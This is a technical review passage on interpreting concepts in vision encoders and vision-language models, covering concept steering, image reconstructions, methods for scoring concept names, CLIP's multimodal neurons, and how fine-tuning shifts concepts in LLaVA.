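Steering needs a language model that can read the encoder's output, and a vision model such as DINOv3 doesn't include one. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) instead turn the altered activations back into a picture. They take one of the concept's top images, weaken or strengthen the concept in its image tokens, and pass the tokens to a decoder, a network trained to rebuild images from them. The explainer can then compare the two versions of the picture.

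If the concept has an activation of z at some token and the researchers multiply it by γ, the token's vector h becomes

h + (γ − 1)zd

where d is again the concept's direction. For an activation of 3, setting γ to 0 subtracts 3d and removes the concept, while setting γ to 2 adds 3d and doubles it. The method keeps the original vector and adds only this change, because the SAE's full reconstruction would introduce other errors into the picture. It also leaves most of the image alone. The change applies only to the most active tokens, which together account for at least 80% of the concept's activation in that image.

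Strengthening a concept to see what changes is most useful when two properties always appear in the same place. One concept's top images showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many of the tails were also prominent, or the birds were in flight. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the concept, the tail became whiter and the pose stayed the same. The concept therefore seems to be about white tail feathers, which the top images alone couldn't establish.

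#### How much the reconstructions help

To test this more widely, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, another OpenAI model, two new images and evidence about a concept. The images were similar overall, and the model had to pick the one that activated the concept much more strongly. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for concepts from DINOv3, with 5,000 pairs of images per column. NABirds and CUB contain photographs of birds, and Cars contains photographs of car models.

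| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description based on top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

For birds and cars, reconstructions added one to two points, whether or not the model also saw images with low activations. On ImageNet, they made the answers worse. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's categories are broader, so the right image is easier to identify without reconstructions. The results for SigLIP 2 were similar, except that reconstructions helped slightly on ImageNet too.

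Showing images that don't activate the concept helped much more, by about six points for birds and cars. Meissen and colleagues similarly found that randomly chosen contrasting images improved descriptions of faces and satellite pictures. Such images are also far easier to get than reconstructions, so it makes sense to add them first.

Most of these scores measure how useful the pictures are to a model that can look at them directly, not how good a name they lead to. Gu and colleagues also tested written descriptions, using 200 concepts from NABirds. Adding reconstructions to the top images raised the descriptions' score from 62.9% to 64.7%. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because with only 1,000 pairs each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Once the explainer had also seen low-activation images, reconstructions made no difference to the descriptions (67.3% without them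 and 67.1% with them), but they raised the score of the model that saw the pictures from 69.4% to 72.9%.

Gu and colleagues think that one short sentence can't describe everything the images show. If so, the name itself is part of the problem, and researchers may do better to keep the images alongside it. In that case, reconstructions are also currently more convincing as an aid for examining a concept than as a way to label it automatically.

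#### When the picture doesn't follow the concept

A reconstruction is useful only if the change to the concept carries over into the new picture. Gu and colleagues checked this by passing the picture through the encoder and measuring the concept again. Its activation had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. In the others, the explainer was given a picture without the intended change.

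Concepts in the classification token, which represents the whole image, did better, at 87.0%. The decoder uses only the image tokens, so it can't directly show a change to the classification token. Gu and colleagues instead find the image-token concepts that most influence the classification-token concept they want to study, then change many of them together. In one example, this turned a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots.

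The main test also left out concepts that were active on a large share of images or had more than 20% of their activation in the background. Leaving them out makes sense for identifying birds and cars. But a concept for soft light or a blurred background could easily fall into either group, so the results don't show whether reconstructions would help name it.

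## How a name is checked

A wrong name can be convincing to someone who reads only the name. Meissen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognize 14 attributes of computer-generated faces, which gave them concepts whose correct names they already knew. They then had GPT-4.1 name each concept from example images. Most of the names were good, such as "Wearing sunglasses" for sunglasses, but GPT-4.1 named the red lipstick concept "Dark/Black Lipstick" and the dark hair concept "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

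Researchers look for such mistakes by testing what a name predicts. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue that a good name should describe which inputs activate a unit strongly and which don't. They connect most failures to names that are too broad or too narrow. For example, "animal" is too broad for a unit that responds only to dogs, and "black cat" is too narrow for one that responds to all cats. A polysemantic unit can easily get a name that is too narrow, because the name may cover only one of its meanings.

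### Broad names and narrow names

Suppose a concept responds to dogs, and we test two names on 100 images that activate it and 100 that don't. The name "animal" fits all 100 activating images and 60 of the others. The name "large dog" fits 70 of the activating images and none of the others.

| Measure | "Animal" | "Large dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of the images fitting the name that activate the concept) | 100/160 = 0.625 | 70/70 = 1 |
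| Recall (share of the activating images that fit the name) | 100/100 = 1 | 70/100 = 0.7 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy (share of all images where name and activation agree) | 140/200 = 0.70 | 170/200 = 0.85 |

If the correct name is "dog", a test that uses only activating images can't rule out "animal", because it measures recall, which is 1 for both names. Testing only on images that fit the name measures precision, which can't rule out "large dog" because its precision is also 1. F1 and accuracy count both kinds of mistake, so only "dog" gets a perfect score on them.

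Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on units from vision and language models. To imitate a name that is too narrow, they removed a random half of each unit's correct labels. To imitate one that is too broad, they added random labels until there were twice as many. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Recall never fell when they added labels, and precision fell for only 46% of units when they removed them. F1 fell for at least 93% of units in both tests. Accuracy failed both tests because most concepts are absent from most images, and even a wrong name gives the right answer for many of those images. Accuracy works in the dog example only because half of the images activate the concept.

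### Comparing the name with the top images

The quickest test uses CLIP to measure how well the name fits the concept's top-activating images. Ferrando and colleagues hide the parts of each image where the concept is inactive, then average the cosine similarity between the name and what remains. Because this test uses only top-activating images, it can't show whether the name also fits images where the concept is inactive.

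CLIP similarity also differs very little between good and bad names. Ferrando and colleagues used steering to name 1,000 concepts from Gemma 3, and the names had an average similarity of 0.186. When they steered with random directions, the names scored 0.179. Because the difference is so small, a single name's CLIP similarity is weak evidence for or against it.

A second test checks whether the named thing appears where the concept is active. Ferrando and colleagues give the name to SAM 2, a segmentation model, which marks the matching part of the image. They then calculate the intersection over union of the marked region and the active region. This can expose a name that describes the wrong part of the scene. If a concept responds to branches but is named "bird", SAM 2 will mark the bird and miss the branches.

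The overlap test needs something a segmentation model can outline, so it suits "bus" better than "soft light". It also fails if the segmentation model doesn't recognize the name. Intersection over union passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' checks, but they calculated it over whole collections of images. Ferrando and colleagues average it over the top images only, which loses much of the protection against broad names. On this test, names from random directions scored 0.149 and names from real directions scored 0.204, a clearer separation than CLIP similarity gives.

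### Generating images from the name

*CoSy* (2024) introduced a test that starts from the name instead of the top images. An image generator makes pictures from the name, and researchers compare the unit's activations on these pictures and on photographs of random subjects. Ferrando and colleagues summarize the comparison as AUROC, the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does, which should be about 0.5 for a useless name and 1 for a perfect one.

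*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead compares the name with other candidate names. If a is the unit's average activation on pictures generated from the name, the score is

(a − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest values are the averages for the worst and best candidates. Suppose pictures of buses, dogs and poodles produce average activations of 1, 7 and 9. "Dog" then scores (7 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.75 and "poodle" scores 1, even if the unit responds to every breed.

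This bias toward narrow names is a general weakness of tests that use generated images. If a unit responds to all dogs but is named "poodle", testing it on generated poodles can't show that the name leaves out other dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues found that when they removed half the correct labels, the measures these tests normally use fell for only 53% to 60% of units. They suggest estimating precision with generated images and recall with real ones, then combining the two into F1.

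Checking a name with generated pictures can also miss a mistake about context. Suppose a concept for branches is named "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". A picture generated from that name contains a branch, so it will probably activate the concept. The name then passes the check, although a reader would think the concept is about birds.

#### Choosing names with the same test

A method that uses generated pictures to choose names has an advantage when researchers also test the names with generated pictures. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a name, generates five pictures from it, and measures the unit's average activation on them. The language model is then given the scores of earlier names and proposes another, usually for ten rounds. For one unit, this changed the name from "pool table" to "weightlifting". *LINE* uses average activation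 because AUROC often reaches its maximum and then can't show which of two names is better.

LINE had the highest AUROC in every comparison, but it didn't always do best on a second test. For a ResNet-18 classifier trained on photographs of places, its AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect, an earlier method that summarizes captions of top-activating images. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used SigLIP to measure how well each image fitted the name, and correlated this with the unit's activation. Describe-and-Dissect did better on that test, with a correlation of 0.064 against LINE's 0.051, and did better again for a larger classifier trained on the same photographs. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, LINE did best on both tests, so its advantage isn't just a result of how it chooses names.

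### Scores for names from steering

Ferrando and colleagues used all of these tests to compare names from top images, from steering, and from the two combined. They took the images for the CLIP and overlap tests from a collection they hadn't used for naming. The table shows average scores for concepts from the middle layer of each image encoder. "Activation" is the concept's average activation on generated pictures, and it isn't comparable between models.

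| Model and method | Overlap | AUROC | Activation | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 3, top images with masks | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3, top images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 3, combined with masks | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3, combined with heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |
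| InternVL3, steering | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| InternVL3, top images with masks | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3, top images with heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.775 | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| InternVL3, combined with masks | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3, combined with heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.252 | 0.191 |

The evidence for combining the methods comes mostly from the generated pictures. With masks, adding steering to the top images raised AUROC by about 0.06 in both models, while overlap and CLIP similarity barely changed. Steering alone was competitive on overlap, but the pictures generated from its names were clearly worse at activating the concept. In a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, the combination with heatmaps reached an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.857 for top images and 0.773 for steering, though steering alone had the best overlap.

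Names based on heatmaps more often describe an animal when the concept seems to be about the background. This could explain why, for Gemma 3, they have higher AUROCs than names based on masks but lower overlap. A picture generated from such a name may include the right background, but the segmentation model will mark the animal.

The generated-picture test was best at exposing names from random directions. Those names had an AUROC of 0.439, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.691 for names from steering with real concepts. The average activation fell from 0.353 to 0.008.

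Researchers can use these scores to reject names as well as to compare methods. Ferrando and colleagues selected the best of three names for each Gemma 3 concept, then dropped concepts whose name had an overlap below 0.2 or an activation below 0.3. About 5,000 of the 7,690 active concepts remained, so roughly a third had no satisfactory name even with three to choose from. Names from top images scored higher on most tests when they resembled the name from steering, so agreement between methods was also a useful sign.

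### Predicting activations from the name

A more direct test is to give a judge model the name and some new images, and have it predict which ones activate the concept. Chiaburu and colleagues have the judge predict an activation from 0 to 10 for every piece of an image, using captions of the pieces. Half of their test images come from those that activate the concept most, and the other half are random. For their Semantic Label Quality score, Meissen and colleagues show GPT-4.1 each image and have it predict only whether the named concept is present. They use up to 100 new images that activate the concept and the same number that don't.

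Comparing the answers with the real activations gives precision, recall, accuracy and F1, as in the dog example. But Meissen and colleagues' F1 scores don't fit the ordinary formula. The name "Old Wooden Interior Background" has a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43, whereas an ordinary F1 always lies between precision and recall. The figures make sense if each is the average of two scores, one for the activating images and one for the non-activating images. For example, a judge that answers yes for 9 of 100 activating images and for none of the others would produce almost exactly these three numbers. That pattern suggests the name was much too narrow.

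With this averaging, "animal" in the dog example scores 0.67, the mean of an F1 of 0.77 for the activating images and 0.57 for the others. "Large dog" scores 0.85, the mean of 0.82 and 0.87. In Meissen and colleagues' experiments with SAE concepts, the best average scores were between 0.67 and 0.71, so a typical name predicted activations about as well as "animal" predicts a dog concept. That is clearly better than guessing, which scores 0.50, but many of the names could still be wrong.

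#### Rare concepts

Testing names on equal numbers of activating and non-activating images makes broad names look better than they are in practice. Suppose a name fits all 100 activating images and 2 of the 100 others. Its precision is 100/102, or 0.98. But if only 1% of natural images activate the concept, then 100 out of 10,000 images activate it, and the name fits those plus 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. The precision is now 100/298, or 0.34, so about two-thirds of the images that fit the name don't activate the concept.

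SAE concepts are often this rare or rarer. Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar problem when half the test images had very high activations and half were random. Making a name too broad normally lowers its correlation with activation for almost every unit, but with this sampling it did so for only 60% of units. A balanced test needs far fewer images, but a larger random sample would be worth adding for any name that matters.

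### Which examples lead to better names

Meissen and colleagues used their score to test how the explainer's evidence affects its names. They studied DINOv3 on faces and satellite images, and UNI2, a model made for tissue slides. Both are vision encoders, not vision-language models, so they turn images into vectors but don't process text. On faces, the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP gave similar scores (67.3% and 69.2%, compared with 67.2% for DINOv3). The results probably apply to the encoders inside vision-language models, but the study doesn't cover concepts in a language model.

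Adding example images helped Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, much as it helped GPT-4.1. Qwen3-VL's score for naming face concepts rose from 48.2% with one image to 57.5% with eight and 59.9% with 24, close to GPT-4.1's 60.9% with 24.

#### Layout

The explainer also saw images that don't activate the concept, and the researchers tried four ways of arranging the two kinds of image. The scores are percentages, and GPT-4.1 wrote the names except where noted in the table.

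| Layout | Faces | Faces, named by Qwen3-VL | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grids, one for each kind | 59.9 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 69.4 |
| One grid, with a row for each kind | 57.3 | 54.3 | 66.2 | 69.4 |
| Pairs joined side by side | 56.9 | 50.1 | 65.8 | 70.4 |
| Separate images, alternating | 56.1 | 50.5 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

Two grids worked best for faces, while separate images worked best for tissue and satellite pictures. Meissen and colleagues think this is because the faces are aligned, so the mouth is in about the same place in every picture and easy to compare across a grid. Tissue and satellite images are not aligned in this way. A layout that works for one explainer may be a poor choice for another, since layout mattered more for Qwen3-VL, whose best and worst scores differed by nearly nine points, than for GPT-4.1, where the difference was under four on faces.

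#### Contrasting images

The choice of images that don't activate the concept had larger effects. The researchers tried random images, real images similar to the activating ones, and pairs of generated images that differ only in the concept. They matched the similar images by either all the concept activations or the model's whole vector.

| Contrasting images | Faces | Faces, named by Qwen3-VL | Tissue | Satellite images |
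|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Lookalikes by concept activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Lookalikes by whole vector | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Generated pairs did best on faces, but on tissue and satellite pictures they did worse than using no contrasting images. Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of concept, since glasses take up a small part of the picture and can be removed, while open water can fill the whole picture.

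This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares collections of images rather than local and global concepts within one collection. Some of the best names from generated pairs on faces describe the whole picture, such as "Nighttime outdoor lighting" (95%) and "Warm yellow/orange colour cast" (89%). A generator can change the lighting without changing the face, so whether a concept can be removed may matter more than whether it is local. The results also depend on the explainer, since Qwen3-VL did better with random images than with generated pairs even on faces. Random images are the safer default because they were never worse than using no contrast images and don't require a specially trained generator.

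The two strategies, generated pairs and random images, also worked for different concepts. Of the 512 face concepts, 116 got a name scoring above 75% from both strategies, 114 from only one, and 281, more than half, from neither. Taking the higher-scoring name for each concept raised the average to 72.1%, but part of that gain comes from using the same scores to choose the name and to measure the result.

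### Checking the score against known attributes

Meissen and colleagues tested the score itself on the 14 facial attributes with known names. The true names scored 88.2% on average. Names that GPT-4.1 produced with random contrasting images scored 85.2%, and those it produced with generated pairs scored 87.5%. The true names didn't reach 100% because the classifiers that defined the concepts made mistakes, and the judge may have made some too.

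This is good evidence that the procedure can recover simple attributes when the concept is clear, but not that every name with a high score is correct. The 85.2% average includes "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "Visible natural hair". With only 14 attributes, a single name falling from 88% to the level of guessing would lower the average by just 2.7 points, nearly the whole difference in average score between the generated and true names.

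A wrong name can also score well if it describes something that usually accompanies the concept. Meissen and colleagues calculate how large this effect can be. Let φ be the correct name's F1 score, and let c be the share of images fitting each name that also fit the other. If the model's errors are unrelated to this overlap, the wrong name's precision, recall and F1 are all about c × φ.

Suppose a concept responds to branches, and the name "branch" scores 0.95. If 90% of the images with branches contain birds and 90% of those with birds contain branches, "bird" scores 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86. A correct name for a less reliable concept could get the same score. Removing the birds from some images would distinguish the two cases, but testing on more images of the same kind would not. The edited pairs that Klotz and colleagues made allow this check.

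Changing the model can provide similar evidence. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts of spatial relations in LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model. GPT-4o-mini described each concept from up to five top examples, then used the description to try to separate new activating examples from random ones. One description, "facing direction relations", got an F1 of 0.8. Removing a concept connected with "above" from the model lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on examples about that relation, but by only 0.1 points on general yes-or-no questions. This supports the name more strongly than classification alone, because it shows that the model uses the concept for that relation.

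### One model as namer and judge

In Meissen and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4.1 both writes the names and judges them. Naghashyar and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini for both tasks, followed by a light human review. A model that does both can make the same mistake twice. If it mistakes dark red lipstick for black, it may name the concept "black lipstick" and then count the same dark red lips as a match when it judges the name. The name would score high, even though a person reading it would expect images of black lipstick.

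A correct name can also score badly if the judge can't recognize what it describes. For example, GPT-4.1 might give a low score to an expert's name for a particular change in tissue. The true names' high scores suggest that this isn't a serious problem for glasses and beards, but there was no such check for tissue or satellite images.

Meissen and colleagues repeated the face experiments with Qwen3-VL as the namer, and the scores were often close to GPT-4.1's. This suggests that the names don't score well merely because GPT-4.1 recognizes its own wording. But GPT-4.1 was still the only judge, so the experiment can't detect its judging mistakes. Repeating the test with a different judge would be an easy improvement. For the most important names, people could answer the same yes-or-no questions about a small sample of images, which would show whether they apply the name to the same images as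 the model does.

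## What has been found about object concepts

Researchers found units for recognizable things in CLIP within months of its release, mainly by looking at top-activating images. Later studies examined learned directions instead of single neurons, and tested whether changing a concept also changes what a model writes about an image.

### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. The best-known example is neuron 244, in the second-to-last layer of a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network rather than a vision transformer. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to images of the word "spider". By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 responds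 to people's faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces.

The name "multimodal" comes from neuroscience. Researchers found a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry, and also to her written name. The word is slightly misleading for CLIP, because its image encoder receives text only as pictures of letters.

The team built a tool that collected the top-activating images for each neuron, and two members discovered the Spider-Man neuron while looking through these images. The team also synthesized images for the neurons and measured how the neurons responded to pictures of dictionary words. Photographs alone would have made the Spider-Man neuron look like a detector of spiders and costumes.

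OpenAI said that most neurons in this version of CLIP were readily interpretable. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt later reached a less optimistic conclusion, finding that CLIP's neurons are polysemantic. The conclusions may differ partly because of what counts as one concept. A neuron that responds to both spiders and Spider-Man has an obvious theme, but a strict reader could say it responds to two concepts that share a word.

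Another neuron responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Activating this neuron could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, which is some evidence that the neuron affects the model's output. The team could not find a neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP often recognized photographs taken there. They suspected that CLIP encodes the city as a direction or in some more complicated way, in which case a search limited to neurons would miss it.

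The language models inside vision-language models have similar neurons. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) plotted the activations of such neurons in LLaVA on the image tokens and found that they were active mainly in the part of the image containing the object named by the corresponding noun.

### The concepts behind an everyday word

Parekh and colleagues looked for directions instead of neurons, and for differences within one kind of object. They applied CoX-LMM to eight words (dog, bus, train, cat, bear, baby, car and cake), learned 20 concepts for each word, and interpreted each concept from its top-activating photographs and its logit lens words.

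Of the "dog" concepts, two are for colour (black dogs and brown dogs), one for long hair, one for small or puppy-like dogs, and one for dogs that are playing or running. Two more depend on what else is in the picture, such as a cat or a herd. Another is for hot dogs, because the researchers selected photographs by the word "dog" rather than by the animal.

Several of these concepts can be active together. For one new photograph, the three strongest were long hair, small or puppy-like, and black-and-white colouring. These are more informative than the word "dog", and a person could check each one against the picture. However, the researchers chose eight of the 20 concepts to discuss in detail, and some of the others, such as the bulldog concept, are less clear.

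#### Where the concepts form

These vectors come from the position where DePALM is about to write "dog", so the concepts could depend on the text as well as the image. To check this, Parekh and colleagues learned another 20 concepts from the image tokens inside the language model. The image tokens come before the text, and attention in this model only passes information forward, so they can't contain anything from the caption. The researchers used 1,752 photographs in which the model's vocabulary layer turned one of the image tokens into "dog".

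The paper shows 12 of these concepts, and six closely resemble concepts from the text position in both their images and their words. This suggests that the language model forms some of the distinctions while it processes the image, then carries them over to the word it writes. The comparison was by eye, so it doesn't measure how much of the dictionary the two positions share.

The photographs also formed sensible groups in earlier layers, where the words from the logit lens did not yet fit. Poor words in an early layer may therefore reflect a limit of the logit lens there rather than the absence of a concept. Relying on the words alone would place the concept's first appearance in a later layer than looking at its images would.

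### How well the words fit new photographs

Parekh and colleagues also calculated CLIPScores for captions written by people, which give a rough upper limit for how well a concept's words can fit a new photograph. The last column below shows the strongest concept's gain over random words as a percentage of the human captions' gain over random words. For "dog", this is (0.610 − 0.519) / (0.783 − 0.519), or about 34%.

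| Word | New photographs | Random words | Strongest concept's words | Human captions | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 161 | 0.519 | 0.610 | 0.783 | 34% |
| Bus | 91 | 0.507 | 0.634 | 0.736 | 55% |
| Train | 147 | 0.496 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 65% |
| Cat | 167 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.798 | 34% |
| Baby | 44 | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.811 | 32% |
| Car | 79 | 0.518 | 0.614 | 0.766 | 39% |
| Cake | 86 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 0.772 | 49% |
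| Bear | 55 | 0.526 | 0.660 | 0.798 | 49% |

The concept's words scored higher than random words for all eight objects, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Results were similar for 30 other nouns, with an average of 0.631 for the concept's words and 0.516 for random words. The human captions have an advantage because they are full sentences about the whole scene, while the concept's words only list one aspect of it.

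Random words are a weak baseline, though. A list that includes "dog" or "puppy" should fit almost any photograph of a dog better than random words do, even if the words that distinguish the concept are wrong. Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, found a similar shortcut in CLIP, the model that calculates CLIPScore. They classified images by comparing them with descriptions such as "California Gull, which has a long, black tail". Accuracy on nine image datasets stayed about the same when they shuffled the descriptions but kept the class names, and dropped significantly when they removed the class names.

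CLIPScore is therefore better evidence that a concept belongs to the right object than that it captures details such as long hair or a brown coat. A harder test would compare each concept's words with those of another concept for the same object. Parekh and colleagues came closer to this with photographs they labelled by hand, where results ranged from 100% correct for hot dogs to 50% for bulldogs.

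#### Checks on the score

Parekh and colleagues also used BERTScore, a measure that doesn't use CLIP. They had a language model turn each concept's words into short phrases, then measured how similar these were to the photograph's human captions. For "dog", the concept's words scored 0.405, random words 0.201, and human captions 0.511. The concepts again scored higher than random words for all eight objects. The same was true of the concepts' own top-activating images in the vast majority of cases.

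However, BERTScore can be higher for concepts learned from random noise than for those learned from real photographs. When the researchers ran the whole procedure on noise images as another comparison, the concepts for "cake" scored 0.366, compared with 0.334 for photographs. Phrases written by a language model probably resemble captions to some degree whatever they describe. CLIPScore separated the two much better, at 0.473 for noise and 0.628 for photographs.

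CLIPScore might also have favoured DePALM because DePALM's image encoder is CLIP. Parekh and colleagues therefore tested two versions with other encoders, one trained on ImageNet's labels and one trained to fill in missing parts of images. The scores barely changed. For "dog" they were 0.611 and 0.602, and the largest drop for any of the four words tested was 0.03, for "train". Many of the concepts were also similar, which suggests that the language model plays a large part in forming them.

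### Steering LLaVA through one unit

The findings so far describe what activates a concept, except for the piggy bank example, which concerns a concept's influence on the model's answers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tested this influence by changing a single SAE unit in CLIP's image encoder and leaving LLaVA's language model unchanged.

The researchers trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 65,536 units on image tokens from a late layer of LLaVA's image encoder and inserted it between that encoder and the rest of the model. To steer the model, they set one unit's activation to a chosen value for every image token. The autoencoder then rebuilt the tokens, and the rest of LLaVA processed them as usual.

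In one demonstration, researchers gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. Without strong steering, the poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they increased the activation of a unit whose top-activating images showed pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. They also lowered the activation of units while LLaVA described real photographs. For a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, as they lowered the knife unit, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then stopped mentioning them, but it still described the board and the strawberries. For a photograph of a laptop next to a holder full of pencils, as they lowered the laptop unit, LLaVA first called the laptop a computer monitor and then stopped mentioning it, but it still described the pencil holder.

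#### The size of the effect

In a broader test, the researchers asked LLaVA to name the contents of an image in one word, first normally and then while steering it by setting one unit to 100. They used CLIP to compare each answer with the unit's 16 top-activating images. If those images show the concept that the unit controls, steering should make the answer more similar to them.

| Input | Units steered | Similarity before | Similarity after |
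|---|---|---|---|
| White image | First 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photographs | First 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

These differences look small because CLIP similarities cover a narrow range. An ImageNet photograph and its correct class name had an average similarity of 0.283, while a photograph and a random class name had 0.185. Steering therefore covered about half of the distance between a random and a correct name: 0.047 out of 0.098 for the white image, and 0.052 out of 0.098 for the photographs. (The paper gives an improvement of about 22% relative to this range, but 22% is simply the increase from 0.212 to 0.259.)

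This is stronger evidence than top-activating images alone, because the images predicted what happened when the researchers steered the units. It also covers 1,000 units, not just a few attractive examples. But an average similarity doesn't show how many of the answers named the right thing. All the steered units were among the first 4,096, which Matryoshka training reserves for broad, common concepts, so the result may not hold for rarer ones.

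The interventions also go beyond normal use. An SAE unit's activation is never negative, so a negative value not only removes the concept but pushes the image tokens in the opposite direction. High values may also produce vectors that LLaVA never encounters with real images. The experiments show that LLaVA can respond to the knife direction, but they give less evidence about how much it depends on that direction to recognize an ordinary knife.

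#### Removing a concept without reversing it

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports a cleaner test of removal. Its version of CLIP learns sparse activations during training, so it needs no separate SAE. The researchers connected it to a language model and asked for the main subject of each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They set the units most associated with the correct label to zero and raised those for a randomly chosen label. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the random one. Raising units sometimes corrupted the output, which is a reason to give the removals more weight.

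Directions learned from labelled examples can have similar effects. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect visual concepts, then steered the models with the directions the classifiers had learned. In the reported examples, the models' image descriptions changed accordingly.

*NeuronEye* (2026) sorts SAE units into groups by concept, selects the groups relevant to the user's question, and activates them only in particular parts of the image. Earlier methods for reducing hallucinations suppressed the same set of units for every question.

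### How fine-tuning changes concepts

In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025), Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changes a model's concepts. They fine-tuned LLaVA on three sets of captions, which emphasized places, colours or sentiments. They used k-means to learn 20 concepts per word before and after fine-tuning, then matched each original concept with the nearest new one.

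Fine-tuning only refined some concepts, which kept most of their words and gained a few related to the new task. Others changed so much that even the nearest new concept shared few words with the old one. After fine-tuning on places, for example, some concepts for "bus" gained words such as "district" and "crossing", while the one associated with "street" changed more smoothly. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the less the words overlapped. A name checked before fine-tuning may therefore be wrong afterwards, even if the model's design is the same.

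#### Predicting the new concepts

Khayatan and colleagues also tried to derive the new concepts from the original ones. For each original concept, they calculated how fine-tuning changed the vectors of the photographs in which it was the strongest concept. They averaged these changes to get a shift vector, then added it to the concept's direction.

Suppose a concept has two photographs, with the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0), so its k-means centre is (2, 0). After fine-tuning, the vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 2). Both have changed by (0, 2), so the shifted concept is (2, 2), which is also the average of the two new vectors. The same is true for any number of photographs. The test therefore largely measures whether the fine-tuned model still groups the same photographs together.

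For most words and all three kinds of fine-tuning, the shifted concepts shared more words with the new concepts than the original concepts did, but the recovery was partial. Recovery was better when the photographs had all changed in a similar way. Khayatan and colleagues measured this consistency as the average cosine similarity between the individual changes and the shift vector. In the example it is 1. If the changes had been (0, 2) and (0, −1), their average would be (0, 0.5), the cosines would be 1 and −1, and the consistency would be 0. After fine-tuning on colours, the correlation between consistency and recovery was 0.65 across concepts for dog, person, bus and car.

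#### Moving from one concept to another

The difference between two concepts in the same model can also be used to steer it. Khayatan and colleagues used this to replace gendered words in captions, turning "a man riding a dirt bike" into "a person riding a dirt bike". They moved each gendered concept towards its nearest neutral one. In LLaVA, this made 632 of 794 gendered captions neutral, compared with 232 when they used a single direction for all captions.

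Specific concepts worked better than a single direction in all three models, but the size of the advantage varied. With specific concepts, 315 of 815 captions became neutral in Idefics2 and 300 of 926 in Qwen2-VL, compared with 237 and 134 with the single direction. The success rate with specific concepts was 80% in LLaVA but 32% in Qwen2-VL, which suggests that findings about one model's concepts don't automatically transfer to another.

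### Concepts shared by images and text

In CLIP, a multimodal neuron responds both to images of a thing and to images of its written name. Models such as LLaVA process text tokens alongside image tokens, so a neuron can be active on either or both. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used this difference to sort neurons into visual, text and multimodal groups, with a fourth group for neurons whose type was unclear.

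Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, did something similar for SAE units and also compared the units' meanings. They examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 units in an SAE trained on the language model of LLaVA-NeXT. For each unit, they collected the five examples with the highest average activation on the image tokens and the five with the highest average on the text tokens. A larger version of LLaVA then described each set, and was allowed to answer that it found no concept.

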